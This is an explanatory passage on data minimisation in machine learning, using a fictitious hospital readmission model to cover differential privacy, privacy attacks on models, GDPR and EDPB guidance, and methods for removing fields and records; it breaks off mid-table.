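# Data minimisation in machine learning, and how it works with differential privacy and access control

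## What data minimisation means in a machine learning pipeline

Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation should collect, expose and keep no more personal data than a stated purpose needs. It is part of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the privacy laws of California and Brazil, and it applies to paper records as well as computer systems. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers, called parameters, to example records. The principle is especially hard to follow in machine learning because the usual way to improve a model is to add more records and more detail about each. These records often describe people. Several systems and many people handle them before the finished model makes a prediction, and traces of them can remain in the model.

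A fictitious hospital group has 20,000 patients and holds 60 fields for each, including age, postcode, diagnoses, medicines, test results and earlier admissions. That makes 1.2 million values. The group trains a model to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of going home, so that nurses can ring those at high risk. It also publishes weekly counts of patients by ward.

### The four working parts

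Engineers divide data minimisation into four practices. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes it as focused collection, early aggregation and minimal retention. Other engineers at Google add a fourth practice, limiting who can access the data.

Focused collection means gathering only what a specific computation needs. The weekly counts need only the ward and date for each patient. The readmission model needs more, and finding out exactly which fields takes experimentation, but it probably doesn't need the phone number of a patient's next of kin. An organisation that collects data for "research" or "service improvement" hasn't specified a computation, so it can't tell when it has collected too much.

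Early aggregation means turning individual records into totals as soon as possible and as close as possible to where the records arise. Each ward can count its own patients and send head office one number a week. If the wards send lists of patients instead, the published table is the same, but head office now holds the lists. Federated learning applies the same idea to training: phones or hospitals train on their own records and send only model updates to a central server. The server needs only the average of those updates, as Hartmann and Kairouz point out about Google's version for Android phones, so it doesn't have to inspect any single update.

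Limits on access apply at every stage of the pipeline, not only to the source database. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a Google review, describes the aim as reducing the information that any actor can reach at every node of the system. A nurse needs the full records of the patients on the ward, while the engineer who maintains the readmission model needs its error rates and almost never a named patient's records. The usual tool for setting these limits is an access control list, a record of which people and programs may do what with a given resource.

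Minimal retention means deleting data soon, both raw and processed. The hospital group's training extract, the cleaned version of that extract and the log files with intermediate results are all copies, and any of them can leak. The medical files themselves stay because doctors need them to treat people, which is a different purpose with its own minimum.

### Minimisation and anonymisation

These four instructions all concern who sees which data while the computation runs. Anonymisation is the separate task of making sure that what an organisation releases does not reveal anything about an identifiable person. Its strictest common form is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Engineers usually achieve this by capping each person's contribution and adding random noise.

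A system can minimise data well without anonymising it. Hartmann and Kairouz measured this gap in Google's Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which words a user wants to highlight. The phones kept their raw data and sent model updates through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets a server learn the sum of many contributions but no single one. This is close to the best that minimisation can do, but the finished model could still memorise something unique to one user, because hiding individual updates doesn't limit what their sum contains. To measure memorisation, the engineers used canaries, which are planted sequences whose traces an auditor can look for in the trained model. They compared models trained with secure aggregation alone against models whose phones had also clipped their updates and added noise. Even small amounts of noise more than doubled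 the score, on which a higher value means less memorisation. The formal differential privacy guarantee remained weak, with an ε in the hundreds (a smaller ε means stronger privacy), so the measured improvement is the better evidence here.

The hospital group's weekly table has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose each ward sends only its count, and in a quiet week the smallest site reports a single patient, in the psychiatric ward. Anyone who knows that a colleague was admitted there that week can infer that it was for psychiatric care. Statistical offices guard against this with a minimum aggregation size, meaning they publish a statistic only if it covers at least a set number of people.

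*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a systematisation of research on data minimisation in machine learning, describes the reverse case, in which a hospital collects all its patients' records in one place and then trains its model with differential privacy. Anyone who studies the finished model learns very little about any one patient. But the hospital has still collected as much data as it would have without differential privacy, and an employee or thief with access to the database can read all of it. Differential privacy can even give the hospital a reason to collect more, since training with a strong privacy guarantee takes more data to reach the same accuracy.

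Researchers define data minimisation differently. Staab and colleagues define it broadly, as any change to the data that reduces the information available to any adversary anywhere in the pipeline. Under that definition, differential privacy is a form of minimisation applied late in the pipeline. Daly and colleagues list minimisation and anonymisation as separate principles. This narrower usage is more practical. If a hospital says it minimises data because it adds noise to its model, its patients have no reason to think that fewer people can read their files.

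### Six places where someone could see the data

Staab and colleagues trace the data through three parties. Clients provide it, a collector gathers and prepares it, and a server trains the model and later runs it. One organisation can fill more than one role. The fictitious hospital group does its own training, while the hospital in their example hands both training and prediction to a cloud company, which adds a party that patients have never dealt with. Someone might get hold of the data between any two steps, and Staab and colleagues distinguish six such points. "In use" refers to the period after training, when the model makes predictions about new patients.

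| Exposure point | Label in Staab and colleagues | What an intruder would find at the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Training data at collection | T-Collect | Full records, as the wards send them in |
| Training data after preprocessing | T-Preprocess | The cleaned extract, perhaps without names and surplus fields |
| Data in use at collection | I-Collect | The record of a patient who is about to go home, on its way to the model |
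| Data in use after preprocessing | I-Preprocess | The same record, cut down to the fields that the model takes |
| Storage | A-Store | Every copy that the group has kept, from training or from use |
| The model | A-Model | Parameters or predictions, from which the intruder has to infer the rest |

A measure applied early in the pipeline often protects the later points as well. If the wards never send a patient's religion, nobody downstream can leak it. Noise that the group adds during training protects patients only against people who have the model, and this protection depends on everyone upstream being honest and competent. An exception to the rule is training on records that patients have encrypted, which is now possible for simple models. The collector cannot read the records, but the model is the same as one trained on the plain records and can leak the same things.

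The two points for data in use are easy to forget because much of the research on privacy in machine learning concerns training. A group could take every precaution in the literature when training its readmission model and still send it all 60 fields for each new patient. Noise added in training does not protect those new patients' data, and the model needs some true information about each of them to make a prediction.

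An intruder in this sense can also be an insider. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), which describes a Google system for analysing data from users' devices, lists insiders who could misuse such a system. A data scientist can write a query that targets a particular person. A platform operator, who may never see a single record, can compute the same total with and without a person's data and subtract to find that person's contribution. Data centre staff control the machines and have physical access to their memory. The engineers who write the platform's software have the widest reach, since a mistake in their code can expose individual records. Code review, in which other engineers read the code before it runs, is meant to check that the software does what its privacy design assumes. According to *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially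 Private Systems* (2020), this review is more important for differential privacy than for most software because no experiment on a running system can confirm the guarantee.

### What an attacker can do at each point

At five of the six points the attacker holds actual data and only has to fill in what is missing. Someone with a trimmed or pseudonymous extract can infer absent fields from the ones that remain, such as diagnoses from age and medicines, or match the records against another dataset that carries names. Trimming can leave records easy to match. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, deleted about four fifths of the values in a set of handwritten digits. With most of their deletion methods, an attacker could still match nearly every original image to its reduced version. The test favoured the attacker, who already held the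 complete originals, and it used images, not records of people. It still shows that records can remain almost as identifiable after most of their values are deleted.

Unlike the other parts of the pipeline, the model contains no table of patients, so an attacker has to infer information about them from its parameters or outputs. Researchers have developed several ways to do this.

Membership inference is an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. Models tend to fit the examples they trained on slightly better than others, and the attacker looks for that difference. In the strongest versions, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues,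 2025) tested this approach by training more than 4,000 language models of up to a billion parameters. It measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a random member than to a random non-member, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Under normal training conditions, the AUC never reached 0.7. For one of the smaller models, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. This complicates data minimisation, because training on fewer records, each repeated more often, can put the people who remain in the data at greater risk.

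Whether this matters depends on what membership reveals. If everyone in the training data has a certain disease, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) notes in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, then finding that a neighbour is in the data reveals the diagnosis, even when no field records it. But he thinks the literature has overstated the danger. Unless the training data covers an entire population, the record that an attacker finds may belong to someone else with the same age, postcode and job, so the neighbour can plausibly deny being in the data. If the data does cover everyone, membership is not a secret. This argument is persuasive when the attacker knows three or four facts about the target, but less so for the hospital group, where an ex-spouse or an insurer might know twenty of the 60 fields, and very few pairs of patients will match on all twenty.

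Attribute inference tries to infer an unknown fact about a person, rather than whether they were in a dataset. *Robust Privacy* (2026) traces the idea to a model that recommended doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. An attacker who knew a patient's background details and recommended dose could infer sensitive genetic markers. The patient did not have to be in the training data, so a privacy guarantee about that data would not have helped.

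With this attack, it is hard to tell a leak from a good guess. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model trained on de-identified hospital records predicted stigmatised diagnoses when the directly related codes were removed from the prompt. Given only demographic details such as age and sex, it did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62. Given the first 50 medical codes from a patient's file, it reached 0.72 to 0.75. Part of that increase comes from ordinary medical inference. For example, the model predicted HIV for a patient whose file showed a very low count of a certain immune cell, as a doctor might. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who went to the emergency department and left soon after, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its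 continuations. Nothing in the prompt clearly pointed to that diagnosis, and Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged the case for further testing because it could reflect a crude correlation or something the model had stored about one individual.

Data extraction recovers the training records themselves. It depends on memorisation, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes as the encoding of particular training sequences in a model's parameters, so that the model gives them a very high probability. A common test feeds the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a training passage and checks whether it produces the next 50. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long near-verbatim passages from commercial systems and, in a few cases with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet,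 entire books. The books tested were skewed towards titles that another model was already known to have memorised, and popular books, unlike discharge letters, circulate in many copies. The result is therefore better evidence that extraction is possible than of how likely it is for any one patient.

Memorisation weakens part of Domingo-Ferrer's case. He argues that an attacker who tries to rebuild a record by testing every possible combination of values faces the same task as someone guessing a cryptographic key, which is hopeless once the record holds 64 bits of information or more. That is right about blind guessing, but if a model has memorised a passage, an attacker can type the opening and the model will output the rest.

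The other tests are also still needed after a good result on one of them. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker could extract a passage and how easily the membership attack could detect it. For the hospital group's readmission model, which returns a single probability, extraction is a minor concern compared with membership and attribute inference. If the group also trained a language model on its discharge letters, to help doctors write new ones, extraction would be the main concern.

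## What the law requires

Under Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. Under California's Consumer Privacy Act, the personal data a business collects, uses, keeps or shares must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which the business collected it, or to a compatible purpose that the business has disclosed. Both tests compare the data with a stated purpose, and neither sets a numerical limit.

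### Three fields under both tests

The record of earlier admissions easily meets the requirement for the hospital group's readmission model, because people who have often been in hospital are more likely to return and no less revealing field provides the same information. The law also requires data to be "adequate", so an organisation can break the rule by using too little data as well as too much. This supports including the field, because a model without it would send nurses to the wrong patients.

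The phone number of a patient's next of kin fails the relevance test. It has no plausible connection with the patient's health, and it belongs to someone who may never have been a patient. The wards have a good reason to hold it, because they may need to reach the family in an emergency, but that reason doesn't apply to the model.

Postcode is a harder case because it may reflect poverty or distance from a clinic, and so may help predict readmission. Suppose that out of every 1,000 readmissions the model catches 700 without the postcode, 703 with the first half of it and 704 with all of it. The full postcode also makes it much easier to match a record to a named person. The group would struggle to justify using the second half under the GDPR, since the model catches almost as many readmissions without it. Lawyers could argue either way about the first half.

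California's regulations take into account the minimum information that the purpose requires, the possible harm to consumers and any safeguards that the business has added. Encryption or quick deletion could therefore help to justify using the postcode. By contrast, safeguards don't make an unnecessary field necessary under Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR.

California's statute exempts patient records that medical privacy laws already cover, so for a hospital there, this test would apply mostly to other data, such as records of visitors to its website. The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a listed exemption applies, such as the provision of care, and even then the processing must satisfy the minimisation requirement.

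### Does a small gain in accuracy make a field necessary?

On the strict reading, a field is necessary only if the organisation could not reasonably achieve its purpose without it. Recital 39, an explanatory passage in the GDPR, and two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union support this reading. In January 2025 the court considered SNCF Connect, a French seller of rail tickets that made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" so that it could address them politely in its messages. The court held that the title was not necessary because a neutral greeting would do. In 2024, in a case between the campaigner Max Schrems and Meta, it held that minimisation forbids a social network from pooling everything it has on a person for targeted advertising, with no limit on time or type of data. The court set this limit even though the extra data presumably made the advertising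 a little more effective.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office takes a similar position in its guidance on AI. Discovering during training that a field improves predictions does not by itself justify collecting it.

On the lenient reading, a field is necessary if it makes the processing work better and no equally effective method is less intrusive. The Court of Justice came close to this in 2008, under the law that preceded the GDPR, when it held that Germany's central register of foreign residents could be necessary if it helped officials apply residence law more effectively. It also held that named records were not necessary for statistics, because anonymous data was enough. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne declined to stop Meta from training AI models on adults' public posts, and accepted that Meta had no equally effective alternative. It decided in urgent proceedings,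 without a full trial.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national regulators agree common positions, uses the same phrase in its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The guidelines explain legitimate interest, a legal basis for processing personal data without consent. The processing must be necessary, meaning that no "equally effective and less intrusive" alternative exists. Taken literally, this favours using the postcode, because a model that catches 700 readmissions is less effective than one that catches 703. But the organisation must also pass a balancing test, in which people's rights can override its interest. The hospital group would have to weigh catching three more readmissions in every 1,000 against using 20,000 people's postcodes.

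Much of this dispute depends on how the organisation words its purpose. If the purpose is to predict readmission as accurately as possible, every field that helps at all is necessary, and few of the 60 would be excluded. The postcode is surplus, however, if the purpose is to catch at least 700 of every 1,000 readmissions. The strict reading has better support when applied to private companies, although none of these European rulings depended on a field that adds a fraction of a point to a model's accuracy. It also requires the organisation to set its target in advance, as do engineers' rules for when to stop collecting data.

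The fines have been for simpler cases of collecting too much data, and neither of these two cases involved a machine learning model. In March 2023 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined the scooter rental company Cityscoot €125,000, partly for recording each hired scooter's location every 30 seconds. Cityscoot said it needed the data to deal with thefts, traffic fines and complaints, but the CNIL replied that the company could have run the same service without tracking customers almost continuously. In March 2025 California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly for making people give more personal information than necessary when they asked it to stop selling or sharing their data.

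### What regulators ask of AI developers

The EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. Under the opinion, processing personal data is not necessary if a developer could achieve its purpose with a model that involves no personal data. The EDPB's draft scraping guidelines of July 2026 apply this general position to developers who gather training data from the web with automated tools. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the final text may differ.

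The EDPB writes that data minimisation does not forbid training on very large datasets, but that the developer must work out before scraping begins which personal data the model doesn't need. The developer should consider synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, and define precise criteria for what to collect. It should filter out unneeded categories, such as bank transactions and locations, and skip sites that are used mainly by children or that signal opposition to scraping, for example through a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid.

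During and after collection, the developer should remove data that a program can recognise by its format, such as phone and social security numbers. Where feasible, it should anonymise or pseudonymise real records, or replace them with synthetic ones.

These filters can find a phone number by its shape, but not the private fact in a forum post that reads "my sister spent March in a psychiatric ward". The EDPB concedes that a developer may not know exactly what it has collected, and that personal data is hard to delete from a trained model. The National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes this candour, but its headline refers to "the limits of GDPR orthodoxy". The concession strengthens the case for measures before collection, since they are the only ones that don't rely on finding the data afterwards.

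Posts about health raise a further problem, because the GDPR's prohibition on processing health data has no general exception for scraping. Drawing on a 2019 ruling on search engines, the EDPB suggests that a developer who collects sensitive data only incidentally might comply by filtering beforehand, deleting any it finds, testing whether the model leaks such data and monitoring the model's output. The hospital group couldn't rely on this for a model trained on discharge letters, since it would be collecting health data on purpose.

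Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its September 2026 report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, covers its supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025, when AI cases rose significantly, partly because of generative AI. The report describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with the regulator before launch. It includes a chapter on data minimisation, alongside chapters on transparency, legal basis and the right to object.

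The regulator intervened early in a case that became public on 4 December 2026. In the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), it reported that several companies had planned to train models on private messages extracted through AI agents, which are programs that users connect to their email or messaging accounts to act for them. The regulator told the companies that such training breaks the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. The user's consent would not cover everyone affected, since the people who write to that user are unlikely to know that an agent is reading their messages.

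The Commission also told the companies that they may not train on health and other sensitive data unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several have promised not to use such data, and talks continue. The statement does not name any company or announce a fine, so no court has tested the regulator's view. The promises concern training, not whether an agent should be able to read all of a user's messages, which is a matter of system design.

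### When data falls outside the law

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so neither does its minimisation rule. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) treat data as anonymous if the chance of someone identifying a person from it, using means they are reasonably likely to use, is insignificant, though not necessarily zero.

The same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The EDPB gives the example of a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records, with nothing in them that identifies anyone, to an independent research institute. The institute decides for itself what to do with the data, so whether the data is personal for the institute depends on whether the institute itself can identify the patients. If the hospital instead hired a company to analyse the excerpts on its instructions, the company would have to treat them as personal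 data, because the hospital can identify the patients.

Under the draft, data is anonymous if it meets three criteria. The table applies them to the hospital group's training extract, with names removed, and to its published weekly counts.

| Criterion | Data meets it if | Extract without names | Weekly ward counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of values belongs to just one person | Fails: with up to 60 fields, almost every record is unique | Meets it, unless a count is one |
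| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record to one about the same person in another dataset | Fails: an insurer could match on age and admission dates | Meets it: there are no individual records to match |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person | Fails: a match reveals the other fields | Fails if a colleague knows that someone was admitted and the only patient was in the psychiatric ward |

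Data that fails a criterion is not automatically personal. The organisation then has to examine whether anyone who might get hold of it could identify a person in practice. *Anonymisation After SRB* calls this one of the most practically valuable parts of the guidance, since it stops the criteria from becoming a crude checklist. It also leaves room for the organisation to judge its own data too optimistically. To limit this, the EDPB says that access restrictions and contracts help but are not enough by themselves to make data anonymous. It also says that organisations should repeat the assessment from time to time, because AI agents are likely to make re-identification faster and cheaper.

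"Meaningful" excludes conclusions that anyone could draw from knowledge of the wider population. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from old loan records which kinds of borrower tend to default, then predicts that a new applicant will default. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but it doesn't make the old records personal data about them. By the same reasoning, the warfarin attack on a patient outside the training data harms that patient but doesn't show that the training data was identifiable.

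A trained model needs the same assessment. Under Opinion 28/2024, a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people it was trained on, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. Anonymising data is itself processing of personal data, and a hospital that keeps the original data must still protect and minimise it even if the model is anonymous.

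### Where differential privacy and federated learning fit

To check whether a conclusion about a person comes from that person's data, the EDPB suggests producing the output with and without the person's records. If the conclusion works equally well both times, it doesn't depend on that person's data. Differential privacy rests on the same comparison, but the limit it sets on the difference can be very loose. An ε in the hundreds, as in Google's Smart Text Selection, meets the mathematical definition but offers almost no support for a claim that the risk is insignificant. The GDPR doesn't specify a value of ε that would be enough.

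Regulators therefore treat differential privacy mainly as evidence of anonymity, and Opinion 28/2024 mentions it in that role. The scraping draft includes neither differential privacy nor federated learning among its minimisation measures, but the UK regulator discusses both under minimisation in its AI guidance. In the EU, federated learning has a stronger claim than differential privacy to count as minimisation, because the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on data protection by design count aggregation and limits on access as elements of minimisation. Neither technique justifies using an unnecessary field. If the hospital group trains on the phone numbers of patients' relatives, it breaks Article 5(1)(c) however much noise it adds and wherever it stores the numbers.

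### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon change parts of this framework. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that pseudonymised records could more easily fall outside the GDPR. Another would have stated expressly that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train AI.

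The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, kept the existing definition, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It reversed its position on AI training. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported on a draft of 15 April 2026 in which the governments rejected the new article, but the position they adopted on 21 October includes such an article. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that people would keep a right to object and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

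None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions will follow. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that developers often rely on legitimate interest already, but that its use for training is legally contested. The new article would settle that question. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb calls the result a massive loophole.

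The article covers whether a developer may use personal data, and minimisation limits how much. The law firm Loyens & Loeff, in *The Digital Omnibus*, read the Commission's original version as leaving necessity and minimisation in force. For the hospital group, the definition of personal data matters more. Under the Commission's version, a research partner that received the extract without names might more easily have fallen outside the GDPR and its limits on data. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a paper in which Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, welcomes the withdrawal of that change but warns that attempts to revive it continue.

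## Training on fewer fields and fewer records

The hospital group's training table has 20,000 rows, one for each patient, and 60 columns, one for each field. Removing columns, or making their values less precise, reduces what the group knows about each patient. Researchers call this vertical minimisation. Examples are leaving out the next of kin's phone number and recording a 67-year-old as "65 to 74". Removing rows, such as by training on only 10,000 of the patients, reduces the number of patients the group knows about. Researchers call this horizontal minimisation.

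Making fields coarser improves privacy for every patient in the table. Removing a patient's row fully protects that patient, but not the patients who remain. For that reason, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2023), in *From Principle to Practice*, concentrate on fields and argue that collecting fewer records does not address many of the privacy concerns behind data minimisation.

### Removing and coarsening fields

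It is hard to guess whether the readmission model needs a patient's exact age, or how wide an age band could be before predictions get worse. *Data Minimization for GDPR Compliance in Machine Learning Models* (Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues at IBM, 2020) describes a way to derive the bands from an existing model. The method uses a decision tree, a simple model that sorts records through a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the patient over 75?"

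1. Run the existing model on a set of records and note its predictions. These don't have to be the records it trained on.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those predictions, splitting until all the records at the end of each branch share one prediction.
3. List the cut-off points that the tree used for each field. If it split age only at 50 and 75, the model needs three age bands. If it never used a field, that field can go.
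4. Replace each record with a typical real record from the same branch, run the original model again, and count how many predictions stay the same.
5. If more predictions survive than the target requires, cut off the lowest level of the tree, which merges some bands. If too few survive, restore one field to full detail, starting with the field whose coarsening hides the least for the accuracy it costs. Repeat until the result meets the target.

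The method coarsens only the records of new people the model makes predictions about. It leaves the original model and the training data unchanged, so it suits systems already in service.

Goldsteen and colleagues tested data minimisation on a survey with eight fields per person, including age, race, work status and number of children, and a neural network that predicted marital happiness. They scored the risk of identification by how rare each combination of values was, with 1 meaning that every record was unique. The complete test records scored 0.788. When every prediction had to stay the same, the score fell only to 0.771. When 2% of predictions could change, it fell to 0.047, and the 2,446 test records had only 222 distinct combinations. The network was right only about 67% of the time before minimisation, and the method achieved much less on a set of loan records with 43 fields. But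 the survey result suggests that a rule against any loss of accuracy, as in the lenient reading of the GDPR, can give up most of the available protection.

Goldsteen and colleagues judged their bands by width, assuming that wider bands hide more. In their 2023 paper, Staab and colleagues object that width is a poor measure of what an attacker can learn. Suppose a field lists four medicines, two for HIV and two for high blood pressure, and the hospital group merges them into two pairs. Any pairing removes half the detail, but a label covering both HIV medicines reveals the diagnosis, whereas pairing each HIV medicine with a blood pressure medicine hides it.

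Their alternative changes both the order of work and the way the tree chooses its questions. The organisation first collects a small, well-protected sample in full detail and uses it to fix the bands. From then on it asks everyone for bands only, during training and in use, so a breach cannot expose exact values that it never held. On census data, 3% of the records were enough to choose bands about as good as those from the full training set. An ordinary decision tree looks for questions that produce groups with the same outcome. Theirs, the Privacy-aware Tree, looks for groups with the lowest value of

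(1 − α) × (how mixed the group is on the outcome) + α × (1 − how mixed it is, on average, on personal fields)

where both measures of mixing run from 0, meaning that everyone is alike, to 1. A good group therefore agrees on readmission while varying widely in age, sex and postcode. The organisation sets α between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives privacy more weight.

One test used US census records to predict whether people had a job. The tree reduced 16 fields with 196 possible values to 34 bands, and the classifier's error rate rose by only 0.01. Ten fields, including race and ancestry, were unnecessary. Everyone aged 20 to 63 fell into one band. An attacker trying to recover the original values from the bands got 23% of them wrong on average, against 27.5% for someone who always guessed the most common value, so the coarsened records gave the attacker little beyond general knowledge of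 the population.

However, averages can hide the risk to individuals. When attackers reported only their most confident guesses, they were right more often. Another set of bands, produced by the same method with a smaller α, left 44 of 223,531 people with a combination that nobody else had. Changing the bands later is also risky. If the hospital group records a patient as "60 to 69" one year and "65 to 74" the next, a thief with both tables can narrow the patient's age to about 65 to 69.

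Organisations have found surplus fields in their data. Norway's tax authority reported using 30 of the 500 variables it had considered for detecting errors in tax returns. Another tax agency paid a fine of €2.75 million after it used applicants' citizenship in a model for detecting childcare benefit fraud, when their residency status would have worked as well.

### Choosing values person by person

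The fields that matter may differ between patients. A kidney test may decide the prediction for one patient and be irrelevant for another with a broken wrist. Ganesh and colleagues therefore treat minimisation as a separate decision about every value in the table, and write it as an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖B‖₁ subject to J(θ̂; X, Y) − J(θ₀; X, Y) ≤ α

where θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ ⊙ Bᵢ), yᵢ)

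X is the table of n people and p fields, and Y holds the outcomes. B is a grid of the same shape as X, with a 1 for each value to keep and a blank for each value to delete, and ‖B‖₁ counts the ones. Person i's record with the deleted values blanked out is xᵢ ⊙ Bᵢ. The model f has adjustable parameters θ, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and J is the average penalty on the complete data. Training on the complete data gives the parameters θ₀, and training on the reduced data gives θ̂. The loss of quality that the organisation will tolerate is α, which is unrelated to the tree's α.

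The organisation keeps as few values as possible, provided that a model trained on them does at most α worse than a model trained on everything. For the hospital group, B has 1.2 million cells. Checking one choice of B requires training a model, so trying them all is infeasible. Ganesh and colleagues used three shortcuts: estimating the effect of each deletion with calculus, learning that effect from many random deletions, and evolving good grids by mutating and combining earlier ones.

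The evolutionary method reduced the records of 11,162 bank customers to 18.75% of their values with a 2% drop in accuracy, and to 6.25% with a 5% drop. In five runs that each kept a quarter of the values, no two results overlapped by more than 25.51%. If that figure is a share of the values kept, two random selections of a quarter of the values would overlap about as much.

This complicates the legal idea of necessary data, because a table can contain many small subsets that serve the purpose equally well. Some will be more revealing than others, but the formula doesn't account for this. Using the formula also requires someone to hold the complete table already, so it can reduce what the hospital group stores and trains on, but not what the wards send in.

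### When to stop adding records

A model's learning curve shows how its error falls as the training set grows, and is the usual guide to how many people's records the model needs. Suppose the readmission model's error on new patients is 0.15 + 1/√n, where n is the number of patients in the training data. Adding patients cannot bring the error below 0.15, because some readmissions depend on factors that aren't recorded in any field.

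| Patients | Error | Mistakes that the next 1,000 patients would prevent, per 10,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.17 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 5 |
| 40,000 | 0.155 | Fewer than 1 |

The first fourfold increase gains one percentage point and the second gains half a point. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) uses this pattern to set a rule that an organisation stops collecting data once the slope of the curve flattens to a threshold it has chosen. The slope here is −1/(2n√n), which is −0.0000005 per patient at 10,000 patients, so using another 1,000 people's records would prevent about five mistakes per 10,000 predictions. If the hospital group decides that this does not justify using those records, it stops at 10,000, half its patients. Training on all 20,000 would prevent about three more mistakes per 1,000 predictions.

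Nobody knows in advance how error will fall as data grows, so their system, FIDO, estimates the curve during collection. After each batch, it trains the model on samples of different sizes, fits a curve to the errors and checks the slope to decide whether to collect more. The curve has three pieces because learning tends to go through three phases: poor results while data is scarce, steady improvement, and then very little further improvement. A single smooth curve fitted to the steady phase predicts too much improvement in the last one. In a test on ratings of local businesses, an observer with every measurement would have stopped after collecting 42% of the available data. FIDO stopped at 41%, and the common single-curve method stopped at 62%.

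FIDO's rule works on averages. When Shanmugam and colleagues fitted a curve to each user separately, the estimates varied widely, and collecting more data sometimes made a user's own predictions worse. They also tried methods that request the values the model is least certain about. These needed less data overall but took most of it from a small group of users. A hospital that asked only its most unusual patients for extra tests would collect less data in total but burden those few patients heavily.

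### What attackers recover from a smaller table

Ganesh and colleagues ran the matching attack on handwritten digits, and nearly every image remained identifiable at a fifth of its original size. They also tried to reconstruct the deleted values in their minimised tables, using general statistics about the population. Significant risk remained even in the smallest tables, because the surviving values predicted the missing ones. If the hospital group deletes a patient's diabetes diagnosis but keeps the insulin prescription, an attacker can still infer the diagnosis.

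The digit images were harder to reconstruct than the bank records but easier to match, in both cases because the images vary so much. Removing people's entire records at random reduced the matching risk in proportion to the number removed, because a removed record can't be matched. Selecting the most predictive fields hardly reduced this risk, because a person's values in a few remaining fields could still be unique.

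The pattern was similar for attacks on the trained model. On the digits, some of the methods made membership inference less successful as the table shrank, but not in proportion to the amount of data removed. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that current minimisation requirements do not by themselves provide the privacy people expect.

To reduce leakage, Ganesh and colleagues scored each value by its usefulness minus a penalty that depended on its field. The penalty for matching risk was higher for fields with many distinct values, such as phone numbers, and the penalty for reconstruction risk was higher for fields that correlate strongly with others. On the digits, a moderate penalty cut the matching risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy, though a heavier one did less well. On a set of employment records, the penalties brought no similar benefit, which the researchers attributed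 to poor tuning.

Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Only What's Necessary*, apply the same principle to surveillance video. Their system looks for unusual events in footage of pedestrians. They reduced the footage in several ways and, for each one, trained a second model to infer private traits, such as gender and skin tone, from video reduced the same way. The more accurately the second model infers these traits, the more private information the reduced footage leaks.

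| Treatment of the video | Detection of unusual events (AUC, %) | Private traits inferred (average precision, %) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 70.2 |
| Frames spaced five apart | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| Frames spaced ten apart | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| People blurred | 75.6 | 62.4 |
| People masked out | 68.4 | 59.1 |
| Background removed | 50.6 | 68.2 |
| Frames spaced five apart and people blurred | 73.9 | 61.4 |

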